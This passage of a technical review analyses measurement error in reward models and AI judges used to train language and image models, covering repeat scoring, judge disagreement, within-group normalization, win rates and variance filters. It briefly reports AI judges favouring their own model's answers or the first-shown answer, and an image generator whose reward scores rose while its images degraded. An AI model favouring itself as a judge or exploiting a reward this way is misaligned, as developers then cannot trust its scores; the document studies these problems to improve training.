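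Averaging everyone's ratings can also produce a precise score that doesn't match most people's preferences. In Kirk and colleagues' sample of US participants, the most popular of the 21 models had only a 45% chance of getting a person's highest rating when shown with up to three others. Adding raters would make the 45% estimate more precise, but most people would still prefer another model.

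## Repeat scoring by reward models and AI judges

People rarely score the same answer twice, but a developer can have an AI judge score it 50 times in a few minutes, each time without access to its earlier scores. But an exact repeat varies only one part of the scoring process. Zheng and colleagues studied a judge of travel plans that gave identical scores to identical text, yet changing only the order of a plan moved one score by two points. To estimate the total error, a developer has to vary every part of the scoring process that could just as well have been different.

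| What the developer repeats or changes | Facet that this exposes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the reward model with a new seed | chance in training | the preference data |
| Scoring with dropout left on | dependence on particular parts of the network | the training run |
| Scoring in batches of a different size | rounding and software faults | the reward model |
| Running the AI judge again | sampling of words | the judge and its prompt |
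| Rewording the judge's prompt | wording | the judge |
| Switching to another judge | the judge's own tastes | the rubric, if there is one |

Scoring with dropout left on can substitute for retraining and takes less compute, but all the scores still come from one training run, so any mistake the network learned in that run will recur in every score.

### Ten reward models that share a network

The ten reward models that disagreed about the Superman answer come from an experiment first described in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) and extended by Banerjee and colleagues in 2025. The researchers trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, as a reward model on about 50,000 preference pairs. Then they froze the network, added nine output layers beside the original one, and trained all ten layers further. Each layer turns the network's internal representation of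 an answer into a score.

They computed the variance of the ten scores for every preferred answer in four sets of test questions. The variance ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in each set, so the scores for a typical answer had a standard deviation of about 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred, compared with 50% when the scores are equal.

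If the errors in two answers' scores were independent, a standard deviation of 2 would make the smallest resolvable gap about 5.5 points, or odds of roughly 250 to 1. The real figure is probably much lower, because the zero point is arbitrary and one layer may score everything two points higher than another without changing any gap. To test for this, Banerjee and colleagues computed how much the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer varied across the ten layers. The gap did vary, so the layers differed by more than a constant, but the result is shown in a chart without an average. The variation could also come from some layers spreading their scores more widely, which would change the size of the gaps but not the ranking of any pair.

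The experiment trained ten layers on the same frozen network, so it also does not test full retraining. Ten separately trained networks could learn to detect different features of an answer, while these layers all received the same features. They also trained on the same batches, so they differed mainly in their random starting values. With the network frozen, the training loss is convex, so the layers could not get stuck in different local minima, and longer training should have brought their gaps closer together. The measured spread could therefore be larger or smaller than the spread among ten fully trained reward models.

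Averaging the layers doesn't remove the mistakes they share. In the 2024 version, the ensemble ranked 95.6% of pairs correctly on the ordinary chat questions in RewardBench, but only 44.5% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

### The same reward model in a different batch

A reward model's results can also change between runs on the same data. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an Interconnects newsletter post by the benchmark's developers, describes a user who ran one reward model three times on the same preference data. Its accuracy was 42.9% when it scored one text at a time, 47.6% with two at a time and 48.0% with three.

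Much of this variation came from faulty software. One program cut off the end of long texts, including the marker at which the reward model produces its score. In another test, a DeBERTa model gave five identical copies of a text in the same batch scores ranging from −2.74 to −1.98. After the developers corrected how the program cut and padded texts and formatted conversations, the accuracy of the user's reward model stayed between 45.2% and 46.1% across four batch sizes.

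These faults are now in the past, but the post also reports that a stronger reward model without them went from 76.4% accuracy at a batch size of 1 to 77.6% at a batch size of 20. That is a net change of 11 pairs out of 985, but more pairs may have flipped, since flips in opposite directions cancel. The model's average reward gap barely changed, from 2.64 to 2.63, so the pairs that flipped were presumably close to ties. Interconnects concluded that an error of 1% to 3% in accuracy was unavoidable.

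### A reward model that learns its own spread

Training many reward models is expensive, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, built one that gives each answer two numbers, a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is then the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over all the gaps that these distributions allow:

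$$P(A \succ B) = \int \sigma_{\text{logistic}}(z)\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(z;\ \mu_A-\mu_B,\ \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2\right) dz$$

Here $z$ is a possible gap, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the normal distribution with the given mean and variance. Training needs only ordinary preference labels. The model can lower its loss by narrowing the spread when it ranks a pair the same way as the label, and by widening the spread when it ranks the pair the other way. Answers whose labels the model cannot predict therefore end up with a larger $\sigma$.

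The labels on one pair can't determine this spread. A gap of 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.95 on each answer predicts a preference of roughly 73%, and so does a gap of 1 with no spread. The model has to use patterns across many pairs to tell these cases apart. The $\sigma$ it learns is not a standard error of measurement, because no answer has been scored twice.

Sun and colleagues don't use $\sigma$ directly as the measure of uncertainty. They use the overlap between two answers' score distributions:

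$$\text{overlap} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/(4v)}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two mean scores and $v$ is the sum of the two variances. If both standard deviations are 1, the overlap is 0.88 when the means are one point apart and 0.14 when they are four points apart. The uncertainty of an answer is its average overlap with many other answers.

They tested whether this measure detects noisy labels by reversing a growing share of the preferences in the training data. Average uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell. It should do this, because a half-reversed dataset contains no information about which response is preferred, while a fully reversed one contains consistent information about the opposite preference. Neither an ensemble of five ordinary reward models nor a reward model with several output layers showed this pattern.

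The test applies to whole datasets, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often the model finds individual wrong labels. The comparison is also uneven because they judged the alternatives only by the spread of their scores, not by overlap. Contradictory labels push the mean scores of different answers together, which increases their overlap even if $\sigma$ doesn't change. The gaps between an ordinary reward model's scores should shrink in the same way, so the learned $\sigma$ may have contributed little to the detection.

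Another weakness of overlap is that it compares answers to different prompts, even though the zero point of a reward score can differ from prompt to prompt. An answer with an extreme score overlaps with few others, so it counts as certain even if the score is wrong.

Learning the spread did not make the scores less accurate. The model ranked 84.2% of RewardBench pairs correctly, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary reward model and 84.8% for the average of five such models, which takes five times as much compute. Its uncertainty was also higher for mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat, which is appropriate because those subjects are unlike its training data.

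### Asking an AI judge 50 times

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often AI judges change their verdicts. The study used 29 questions from ten categories, such as coding, writing and ethics. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, acted as judges. Each judge compared every pair 50 times, with the answers in random order, and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

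| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Mean score gap between the two answers | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Few questions had a flip rate close to the mean, which was 13.6% over both judges. About half of the questions averaged 2.9%, and the rest averaged 23.6%. The rate of 56% was possible because the judge could also declare a tie, so the most common verdict on that question got only 44% of the votes.

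Yagubyan's estimate that about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun is too low, because it comes from the flip rate, which compares a single vote with the majority of 50. Two single votes disagree more often, since either one can differ from the majority. Based on the averages for the stable and unstable halves, and ignoring ties, two single votes could disagree up to 21% of the time.

Yagubyan then drew smaller sets of votes to see how many it takes to reproduce the majority verdict. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, three votes about 90% and eleven votes 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 votes to reach 90%, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%. A developer who collects eleven votes for every pair would therefore waste most of them on questions that needed only one, and still have too few for the nearly even questions. Yagubyan recommends screening every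 pair with five to ten votes and using 20 to 50 on the borderline ones.

The scores from 1 to 10 can be converted into a smallest resolvable gap. Repeated scores of the same answer had a variance of 0.359, which gives a standard error of measurement of 0.60 for one score and a smallest resolvable gap of

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 0.60 \approx 1.66$$

That is more than four times the larger of the two mean gaps. With one score per answer, the measured gap would have the right sign 66% of the time if the true gap were 0.36, and 59% if it were 0.19. Resolving these gaps would take about 22 and 77 scores per answer, respectively.

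This variation within items made up 44.7% of the total variance in scores. Yagubyan attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but those are differences between answers to different questions, and training compares answers to the same question. If two answers truly differ by 0.36 points, a single score tells them apart with a reliability of only about 0.15.

Other changes to the setup also affected the verdicts. Setting the temperature to zero (effectively greedy decoding) cut the mean flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one question. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, but each majority came from 20 votes, so some might have changed without any rewording. The two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions.

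Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of questions. This figure is hard to interpret because "A" labels both the answer shown first and GPT-4o-mini's own answers. If the order really was random, the judge may have been favouring its own model's writing, as Yagubyan acknowledges. With a random order, a preference for the first position would have appeared as flips, so some of the apparent randomness would be systematic error.

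The test used only 29 questions, and both judges are small, older models from one provider. Their verdicts flip more often on these close pairs than they would on a typical mixture of good and bad answers. But the pairs are a reasonable stand-in for answers that one policy writes to the same prompt, which also tend to be similar.

### How much depends on the judge

Scoring an answer repeatedly with one judge doesn't show how another judge would have scored it. That requires a crossed design, in which several judges each score every answer. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had three models each write ten conversations for each of the 80 questions in MT-Bench. Five judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every conversation from 1 to 10, which gave 4,000 scores per model.

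These data resemble the groups of answers in GRPO training. The variance between a model's ten conversations on the same question represents the differences that training is meant to reward. The residual combines chance with each judge's bias toward particular questions and answers. The smallest resolvable gaps in the table follow from the variance components that Zhu and colleagues estimated.

| Model that wrote the answers | Variance between its answers to one question | Residual variance | Reliability of one score | Smallest resolvable gap, same judge for both answers | Smallest resolvable gap, judge drawn at random for each answer |
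|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.266 | 1.486 | 0.15 | 3.38 | 4.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.238 | 1.130 | 0.17 | 2.95 | 3.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.076 | 0.564 | 0.12 | 2.08 | 2.63 |

Two answers from GPT-5.2 to the same question typically differ by about 0.4 points, a fifth of the smallest resolvable gap. The true reliabilities are somewhat higher than the table shows, because the residual includes some effects that cancel when two answers to the same question are compared. For instance, a judge may mark down every answer to a particular question. Averaging all five judges raises the reliabilities to between 0.40 and 0.51.

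Zhu and colleagues instead studied a model's average score on a benchmark. A judge's severity doesn't cancel out of that average, and with a single judge it accounted for more than 94% of the average's variance. Judges also differed in which models they favoured. As a judge, Qwen ranked Qwen first, scoring it 8.02 and GPT-5.2 7.91, while GPT-5.2 gave itself 8.67 and Qwen 6.10.

CyclicJudge assigns judges in rotation, so the first judge scores the first answer, the second judge scores the second, and so on. Every judge scores equally many answers, so differences in their severity cancel in the average, and each answer still needs only one judge call. With five judge calls per question, rotation reduced the variance by about a third compared with choosing judges at random.

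Rotating judges within a GRPO group would be a mistake, though, because the advantages would partly reward answers for being scored by a lenient judge instead of a strict one. A developer who wants to use several judges without adding judge calls should rotate them between prompts and have one judge score the whole group. Zhu and colleagues describe such a rotation for benchmarks with one answer per question.

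How harshly a judge scores overall matters less for training than its opinions about particular answers. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates these opinions from chance by repeating every combination of judge, prompt wording and temperature eight times. Three judges rated how conservative 150 texts were on a scale from 1 to 5. The variance was 0.880 for stable differences between texts, 0.155 for the judges' disagreement about particular texts, and 0.111 for variation between exact repeats.

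A developer who measured only exact repeats would put the smallest resolvable gap at 0.92 points. Adding the disagreement between judges raises it to 1.43. The same components show how far further calls reduce it, if the score should represent judges of this kind in general:

| Calls per text | Smallest resolvable gap |
|---|---|
| One judge, once | 1.43 |
| One judge, three times | 1.21 |
| One judge, any number of times | at least 1.09 |
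| Three judges, once each | 0.83 |

Calling three judges once each therefore reduces error more than calling one judge a thousand times. Kishore's simulation gave a similar result, but these components come from real judges. They leave out smaller sources of error, such as prompt wording. The texts also answered different prompts, so some of the judges' disagreement would cancel when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

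In a second experiment, Messing had three judges decide whether models had responded safely to 141 hazardous prompts. Disagreement between judges about particular items made up 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges agreed on most items and disagreed on a small number of borderline responses. In a smaller follow-up, the judges were three of the strongest models available at the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Their disagreement made up 60.6% of the variance, compared with 23.8% for the original judges in the same analysis. Messing takes this as a sign that stronger judges disagree more, but the share can also rise without any increase in absolute disagreement if the other components shrink.

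Messing's five wordings were paraphrases written by a language model, so they probably understate the effect of wording. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) varied the prompt much more, comparing nine strategies such as giving examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning and translating the instructions into the language of the answer. Four judges used these strategies on texts in 27 languages, producing more than a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy 1.2%, and the interaction between the two 5.6%.

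The combination of judge and strategy matters because a change of prompt can have opposite effects on different judges. On a five-point scale, translating the instructions raised the average score from Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered the average from Aya Expanse by 0.32. On translation tasks, judge and strategy had similarly small effects, 0.6% and 0.7%. Gemma 3 gave unusually low scores with only the basic instructions, which inflates both the judge's share and the combined share.

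None of these percentages measures the error in a reward gap. If one judge with one prompt scores both answers, its average severity cancels out of the gap, along with any shift the prompt causes in that average. The prompt can still change how much higher the judge scores one answer than the other. Mehrabi and colleagues did not estimate this effect, and they did not repeat identical scorings to measure random variation. Their result does imply that if developers change the judge or its prompt partway through training, scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

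### Repeatable scores that cannot separate answers

Some judges are far more consistent than Yagubyan's. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards*, a judge that worked from a rubric agreed with itself 98.3% of the time. Answers to narrow yes-or-no questions vary less by chance than answers to "Which response is better?" A developer with such a judge would gain almost nothing from running it again.

Even so, high self-agreement can hide noise in the cases that matter. A judge that gives the same verdict every time on 96.6% of criteria and picks at random on the other 3.4% also agrees with itself 98.3% of the time. If two answers get the same verdicts on all the criteria it judges consistently, the random verdicts determine the whole gap between their scores. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* found a milder version of this, with lower agreement on the criteria that some answers passed and others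 failed.

A judge can also be consistent because its scores are too coarse to reflect differences between answers. A judge that gives every answer 9 out of 10 has a standard error of zero but never separates two answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports that coarse scores tied on 67% of pairs, although the judge could separate many of those pairs when it compared the answers directly. A tie between coarse scores therefore doesn't show that two answers are equally good.

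This suggests that the scores in Yagubyan's study may have hidden real differences between answers, since the averages were about 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, near the top of the scale. Yagubyan argues instead that direct comparison creates false certainty, because the judges picked winners although their average scores for the two answers were nearly the same. But chance alone would produce a gap of less than 0.1 between two averages of 50 scores, and the observed mean gaps were two to four times that. The statistical test that found no difference checked only whether one model's answers scored higher over all 29 questions, so it would miss differences that favoured one model on some questions and the other on others.

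Direct comparison was also much more repeatable. A single vote matched the majority 86.6% of the time, while single scores would put answers with such small gaps in the right order only 59% to 66% of the time. The extra consistency may not reflect quality, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is also perfectly consistent, and Yagubyan had no human judgments of these pairs to check against.

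In Messing's data, variation between exact repeats made up 31.4% of the variance when judges compared texts in pairs, against 9.1% when they rated texts. Stable differences between items made up 13.1% of the variance for comparisons and 72.4% for ratings. These figures are not directly comparable, since a forced choice between two similar texts will vary a lot, and Messing warns that the two setups also asked different questions. In Messing's simulations, ratings and comparisons recovered the true order equally well under ideal conditions. Ratings became less accurate when judges gave scores that were too close together or used the scale inconsistently, while comparisons stayed about as accurate.

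### When to repeat, add judges or compare directly

Running the same judge again helps when most of the error is random, as when the judge samples at a nonzero temperature and scores on a fine scale. It can also help with a coarse scale. If a judge gives two answers sometimes a 9 and sometimes a 10, averaging many scores shows which answer gets a 10 more often, whereas a judge at temperature zero would return the same tie every time. Repeats are also enough if the developer has chosen one judge's opinion as the standard.

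Otherwise, the money is better spent on different judges. Messing tested judges on whether texts favoured one country over another and compared their answers with the majority answer of nine people. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature agreed with the majority 77.7% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised agreement to 80%, which beat 73% of the single combinations. The gain is modest, but a developer who picks one combination can't know in advance whether its agreement will be closer to 66% or 84%. The combinations were most often wrong on the texts they disagreed about most, so a few varied judgments can show where more are worth paying for.

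A developer can run a pilot to find the largest source of error before committing to a design. Messing found that a pilot with 30 items, three wordings and about $16 of judge calls identified the same main sources of error as the full experiment. For ratings, though, the pilot underestimated the total error variance by about a quarter.

Comparing answers directly makes sense when scores tie or cluster near the top of the scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers. Eight answers need eight scores but 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel a preference for position. Messing recommends ratings when the scale has at least seven points and judges use it well, and comparisons when they don't.

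Repeat scoring alone is an impractical way to distinguish scores of 7.1 and 7.2. With the chance variation that Yagubyan measured, resolving that gap would take about 276 scores of each answer, and the result would still be the preference of one judge with one prompt.

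## Training experiments on the magnification of small gaps

In theory, within-group normalization turns tiny score differences into advantages as large as those from big differences. To see whether this harms the trained model, researchers can train the same policy on the same prompts twice, once with division by the group's standard deviation and once without.

### Training with and without the division

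*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports such a comparison. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chats. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored them. GPT-4o then compared the trained policy's answers with those of a reference model on two benchmarks. A third test counted how many of the policy's answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

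| Measure | Before training | Trained with the division | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | 31.9% | 48.7% | 52.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 7.1% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct answers per prompt | 5.28 | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Both quality and diversity improved without the division, although the policy regained only 0.20 of the 3.20 distinct answers it had lost in ordinary training. The researchers repeated the comparison with two rewards that also favour unusual answers. The AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.3 points with the first and 3.5 with the second. With the second, the number of distinct answers also rose from 3.35 to 5.49, but the creative-writing win rate fell by 0.9 points.

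On competition mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong, the division made almost no difference. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 23.4% of the problems on the first attempt when trained with the division and 23.5% without it. The paper attributes this to the lack of noise in these rewards, but yes-or-no scores would limit the magnification even if the program made mistakes. The two experiments also used different policies and tasks, and only the chat experiment had a KL penalty, so comparing them doesn't show that noise caused the different results.

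The chat result has possible explanations besides measurement error. Leaving out the division moves weight from prompts with close scores to prompts with widely spread scores, even when every score is correct. It also changes how strong the reward is relative to the KL penalty. The researchers did not measure how much of the spread on each prompt was error. Their experiment is good evidence for leaving out the division with a reward model like this one, but weaker evidence that measurement error is why this helps.

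### Win rates instead of scores

Image generators show a more visible failure. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using eight images per prompt and reward models that gave similar images nearly identical scores. As training went on, the scores rose while the images got worse. With the reward model HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated and quality collapsed at around step 160. With another, UnifiedReward, the images became unnaturally dark.

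Wang and colleagues attribute the images' failure to the magnification of these tiny gaps, which they call "illusory advantage". This explanation fits the results, since HPSv2's scores were closer together than UnifiedReward's and the images trained with HPSv2 failed sooner. But the comparison covers only two reward models, which differ in more than the spread of their scores.

The proposed remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward:

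$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the comparison model prefers image $i$ to image $j$, and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues then normalize the win rates within the group, so they keep the division.

Wang and colleagues tested how well the images matched 600 written descriptions, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the judge. FLUX.1-dev scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training on UnifiedReward's scores and 69.5 after training on win rates. However, the win-rate run also used a different reward model, UnifiedReward-Think, to make the comparisons. When they instead trained on win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's own scores, the model scored 64.3. The switch to win rates thus accounts for 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over training on UnifiedReward's scores, and the new reward model accounts for the rest.

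The converted scores also made the images darken much less. Wang and colleagues therefore call relative comparison the key to stable training. Relative comparison may explain the reduced darkening, but the better match to the descriptions came mostly from the new reward model.

Win rates limit the effect of an error without removing it. If eight images have a strict order, the best one always gets an advantage of 1.53, whether it leads by 0.001 or by 5. With normalized scores, a single outlier can get up to 2.65, so one wildly wrong score does less damage after conversion to win rates. Small errors, however, can do more damage. Suppose four images score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 4.00:

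| Score | Advantage from scores | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | −0.60 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 3.01 | −0.58 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| 3.02 | −0.55 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| 4.00 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.34 |

The 0.01 gap between the first two images becomes an advantage difference of 0.02 with scores and 0.89 with win rates. Training also strengthens the third image instead of weakening it. If rescoring can change a score by more than 0.01, the order of the first three images is mostly chance, and win rates magnify those chance differences about 38 times. A strict ranking gives win rates the same wide spread whether or not the images really differ, though Wang and colleagues present that spread as a benefit.

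Direct comparisons can provide information that converted scores lack. If the comparison model chooses at random between equally good images, their win rates are closer together than in a strict ranking. With eight images and 28 coin tosses, the standard deviation is typically 0.19, compared with 0.33 for a strict ranking. The smaller spread suggests that the model cannot tell the images apart. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference because it rescales both spreads to 1. Using win rates without the division would preserve it, but Wang and colleagues did not report such a run.

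They did test random error by reversing each comparison with 10% probability. The score fell from 69.5 to 67.9, still well above the 63.6 from training on UnifiedReward's scores. The test was fairly mild because each win rate averages seven comparisons. If the images have a consistent true order, the win rates keep a reliability of about 0.84. The test also doesn't cover systematic errors, such as a constant preference for darker images.

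In a study of jokes, *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026), an AI judge compared 24 jokes per prompt in pairs, and the results were turned into ratings and normalized within each group. Training on these comparison-based ratings also did not improve a model that had already learned from the ten highest-rated jokes per prompt. The method reweighted a fixed set of jokes instead of having the policy write new ones, so the result reveals little about the effect of the division itself.

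### Leaving out prompts with little spread

Another remedy is to skip the prompts on which the scores barely vary. *RAGEN-2* supports this with a lower limit on the error of a normalized update. For one prompt with $K$ answers, observed reward variance $V$ and error variance $\sigma^2_e$, the average squared error is at least

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_e}{V}\cdot\mathbb{E}\|s\|^2$$

where $s$ is the direction of parameter change that makes an answer more likely. Because $V$ includes the error variance, the middle fraction equals one minus the reliability. In the worked example with one rater it is 0.75/1.00, or 0.75. If the answers become more alike and their variance falls from 0.25 to 0.05, it rises to 0.75/0.80, or 0.94. It can't exceed 1, the point at which the scores are all error.

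The filter ranks the prompts in each batch by reward variance and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 90% of the total variance. In one experiment this kept 3.2 of every 8 prompts on average. The researchers tested it on a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban), a slippery grid the policy must cross (FrozenLake) and two kinds of mathematics problem. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's best success rates without and with the filter.

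| Training method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| GRPO, with the division | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO, without the division | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

If the filter works by preventing magnification, it should help more when training includes the division. The average gain over the four tasks was 2.4 points for GRPO, which includes the division, and 0.8 for Dr. GRPO, which doesn't. But PPO, an older method that estimates advantages with a separate network and doesn't normalize within groups, gained 6.9 points, so the filter must do something besides preventing magnification.

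*RAGEN-2* attributes most of the benefit to the terms that accompany the reward, a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output. These terms push equally hard on every prompt, while the reward pushes more weakly where its variance is low. On low-variance prompts they outweigh the reward, and the policy drifts towards stock reasoning that doesn't depend on the question. This can happen even when the rewards contain no error.

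In Sokoban, the policy solved 21.1% of the puzzles when trained only on the quarter of prompts with the highest reward variance, and 11.0% when trained only on the lowest quarter. A program computes the reward, giving 10 points for solving the puzzle and subtracting 0.1 for each move, so a gap of 0.1 can exactly measure one extra move. The policy learned little from the low-variance prompts because the differences between attempts were trivial, even though the scores were correct.

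The table also gives a reason not to always leave out the division. Without the filter, GRPO reached 70.9% on FrozenLake and Dr. GRPO only 23.2%. The reward there is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the standard deviation is at most 0.5, and dividing by it at least doubles the reward's contribution to the gradient. Without the division, the penalties weigh more heavily relative to the reward, which may explain the lower score. Dr. GRPO also leaves out an adjustment for answer length, so the division may not be the only cause.

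In another FrozenLake experiment, the researchers made the game more random, so that luck decided more of each reward. The filter helped at randomness levels from 0% to 50%, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. Luck raises the variance of the rewards just as skill does, and a filter based on variance keeps both. Distinguishing real differences from noise requires scoring the same answer repeatedly.

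The filter also helps only when prompts differ in how much their scores vary. If all prompts are about equally informative, skipping some of them wastes data. In two Sokoban runs, the standard deviation of the prompts' variances was larger than the mean variance, and the filter raised performance by 3.2 and 4.6 points. In a FrozenLake run with GRPO, the standard deviation was a third of the mean, and the filter lowered performance by 5.0 points.

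### When magnifying one vote did no harm

The most extreme magnification in these studies is the worst case Li and colleagues describe for their recommender, in which averaged scores let one person's vote out of 40 count for 40 times its share.

In one run on Llama-3.2-3B with averaged scores, the policy's KL divergence from its starting version rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A similar run on Qwen3.5-2B, with added controls on list length, trained normally.

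They also compared per-group scaling with batch scaling, which subtracts each group's average but divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(\text{group})}{\text{std}(\text{batch})}$$

A batch contained 384 lists, so a single group had little effect on the divisor. The table gives the share of people's suggestions that appeared in Qwen3.5-2B's list of 20 titles after 2,000 training steps.

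| A title's score | Per-group scaling | Batch scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if one randomly drawn person named it | 21.1% | 20.9% |
| Share of all the people who named it | 22.5% | 22.0% |
| 1 if anyone named it | 22.5% | 21.8% |

Per-group scaling did slightly better than batch scaling with all three rewards, including the averaged scores that it can magnify most. But with the reward in the last row, larger models did equally well under either kind of scaling. With one person's reply as the reward, per-group scaling did better in six of ten combinations of model and dataset, and batch scaling did better in the other four.

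The method in the last row of the table deliberately magnifies single votes by giving a film that one person named the same score as a film that everyone named. Over three training seeds, it did as well as averaging, with a difference of 0.08 points and an interval from −0.45 to 0.29. Magnifying these small gaps was probably harmless because they usually point in the right direction. In the film data, 88% of the titles were named by only one person, and the test gives credit for those titles too.

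Li and colleagues also tried normalizing before averaging, computing a separate set of advantages for each person's reply and then averaging the sets. Each set starts from yes-or-no scores, so the divisor can't become tiny. This method raised the result by 0.93 points over training on one reply at a time, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.04 over three seeds. A developer with several yes-or-no judges could combine their verdicts in the same way.

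### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ most in how they treat a group with close scores compared with a group with widely spread scores. Suppose a batch contains only the two groups from the earlier example: one with scores of 7.1, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.0, and one with scores of 7.1, 7.1, 9.1 and 5.1. The table shows the advantage of the best answer in each group, counting a tie as half a win.

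| Method | Best answer, close scores | Best answer, wide scores |
|---|---|---|
| Per-group scaling | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| No division | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Batch scaling | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Win rates with per-group scaling | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Filter that keeps 90% of the variance, then per-group scaling | 0 | 1.41 |

Leaving out the division and scaling over the batch both preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. At each step, the two methods differ only by a factor shared by all groups, which changes the strength of the reward relative to a KL penalty. Batch scaling keeps that balance steadier if the spread of the scores drifts during training. With either method, a prompt on which the reward model makes large errors still gets a large weight.

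Win rates don't help with the close group, but they limit outliers. They are also slower. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, scoring took 7 seconds per step instead of 3 with eight images per group, and 22 instead of 5 with sixteen. The filter removes the close group altogether, even if its gaps are reliable.

A milder filter skips only groups in which every answer ties. Li and colleagues tried this with their recommender, drawing new requests to replace the skipped ones. It improved the result by only about 0.2 points and tripled the time per step. Tied groups already have advantages of zero, so skipping them removes no error.

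For learned scores that lie close together, the chat experiment favours leaving out the division, and batch scaling should have much the same effect as leaving it out. With yes-or-no scores, the division can magnify gaps only a little, and it sometimes helped. Part of the benefit may come from the extra weight it gives to rare successes, which is also the bias towards very hard and very easy questions that Liu and colleagues objected to.

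Because of that reweighting, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of measurement error. Isolating it would require four runs: exact scores and scores with added error, each with and without the division, all with updates of the same overall size. If the division magnifies error, the added error should hurt performance more in the runs that include the division. Wang and colleagues added random error only to runs with the division. The FrozenLake experiment added randomness to the game, which made the task harder as well as making the rewards noisier.

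Li and colleagues came closest. They scored lists against one, two, four or all of the replies to a request, leaving the model and the requests unchanged. Under batch scaling, performance rose with the share of noise removed, and scoring against all the replies gained 1.4 points over scoring against one. This is direct evidence that random error in rewards slows training. Under per-group scaling they found no such trend, though one would expect a stronger trend if the division made noise more harmful. The division may have made training less sensitive to noise, or its magnification of fractional scores may have cancelled the benefit of averaging. But in the table of test results, also under per-group scaling, scoring against all the replies gained 1.4 points over scoring against one, so the absence of a trend is uncertain.

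## Training experiments that turn small gaps into ties

Not dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps small gaps small, but the policy still learns from them. A stricter remedy is to treat every gap below a threshold as a tie, so that training favors neither answer over the other. With three or more answers, these ties can be inconsistent. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the answers score 0, 0.6 and 1.2. The first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the first and third differ by more than the threshold.

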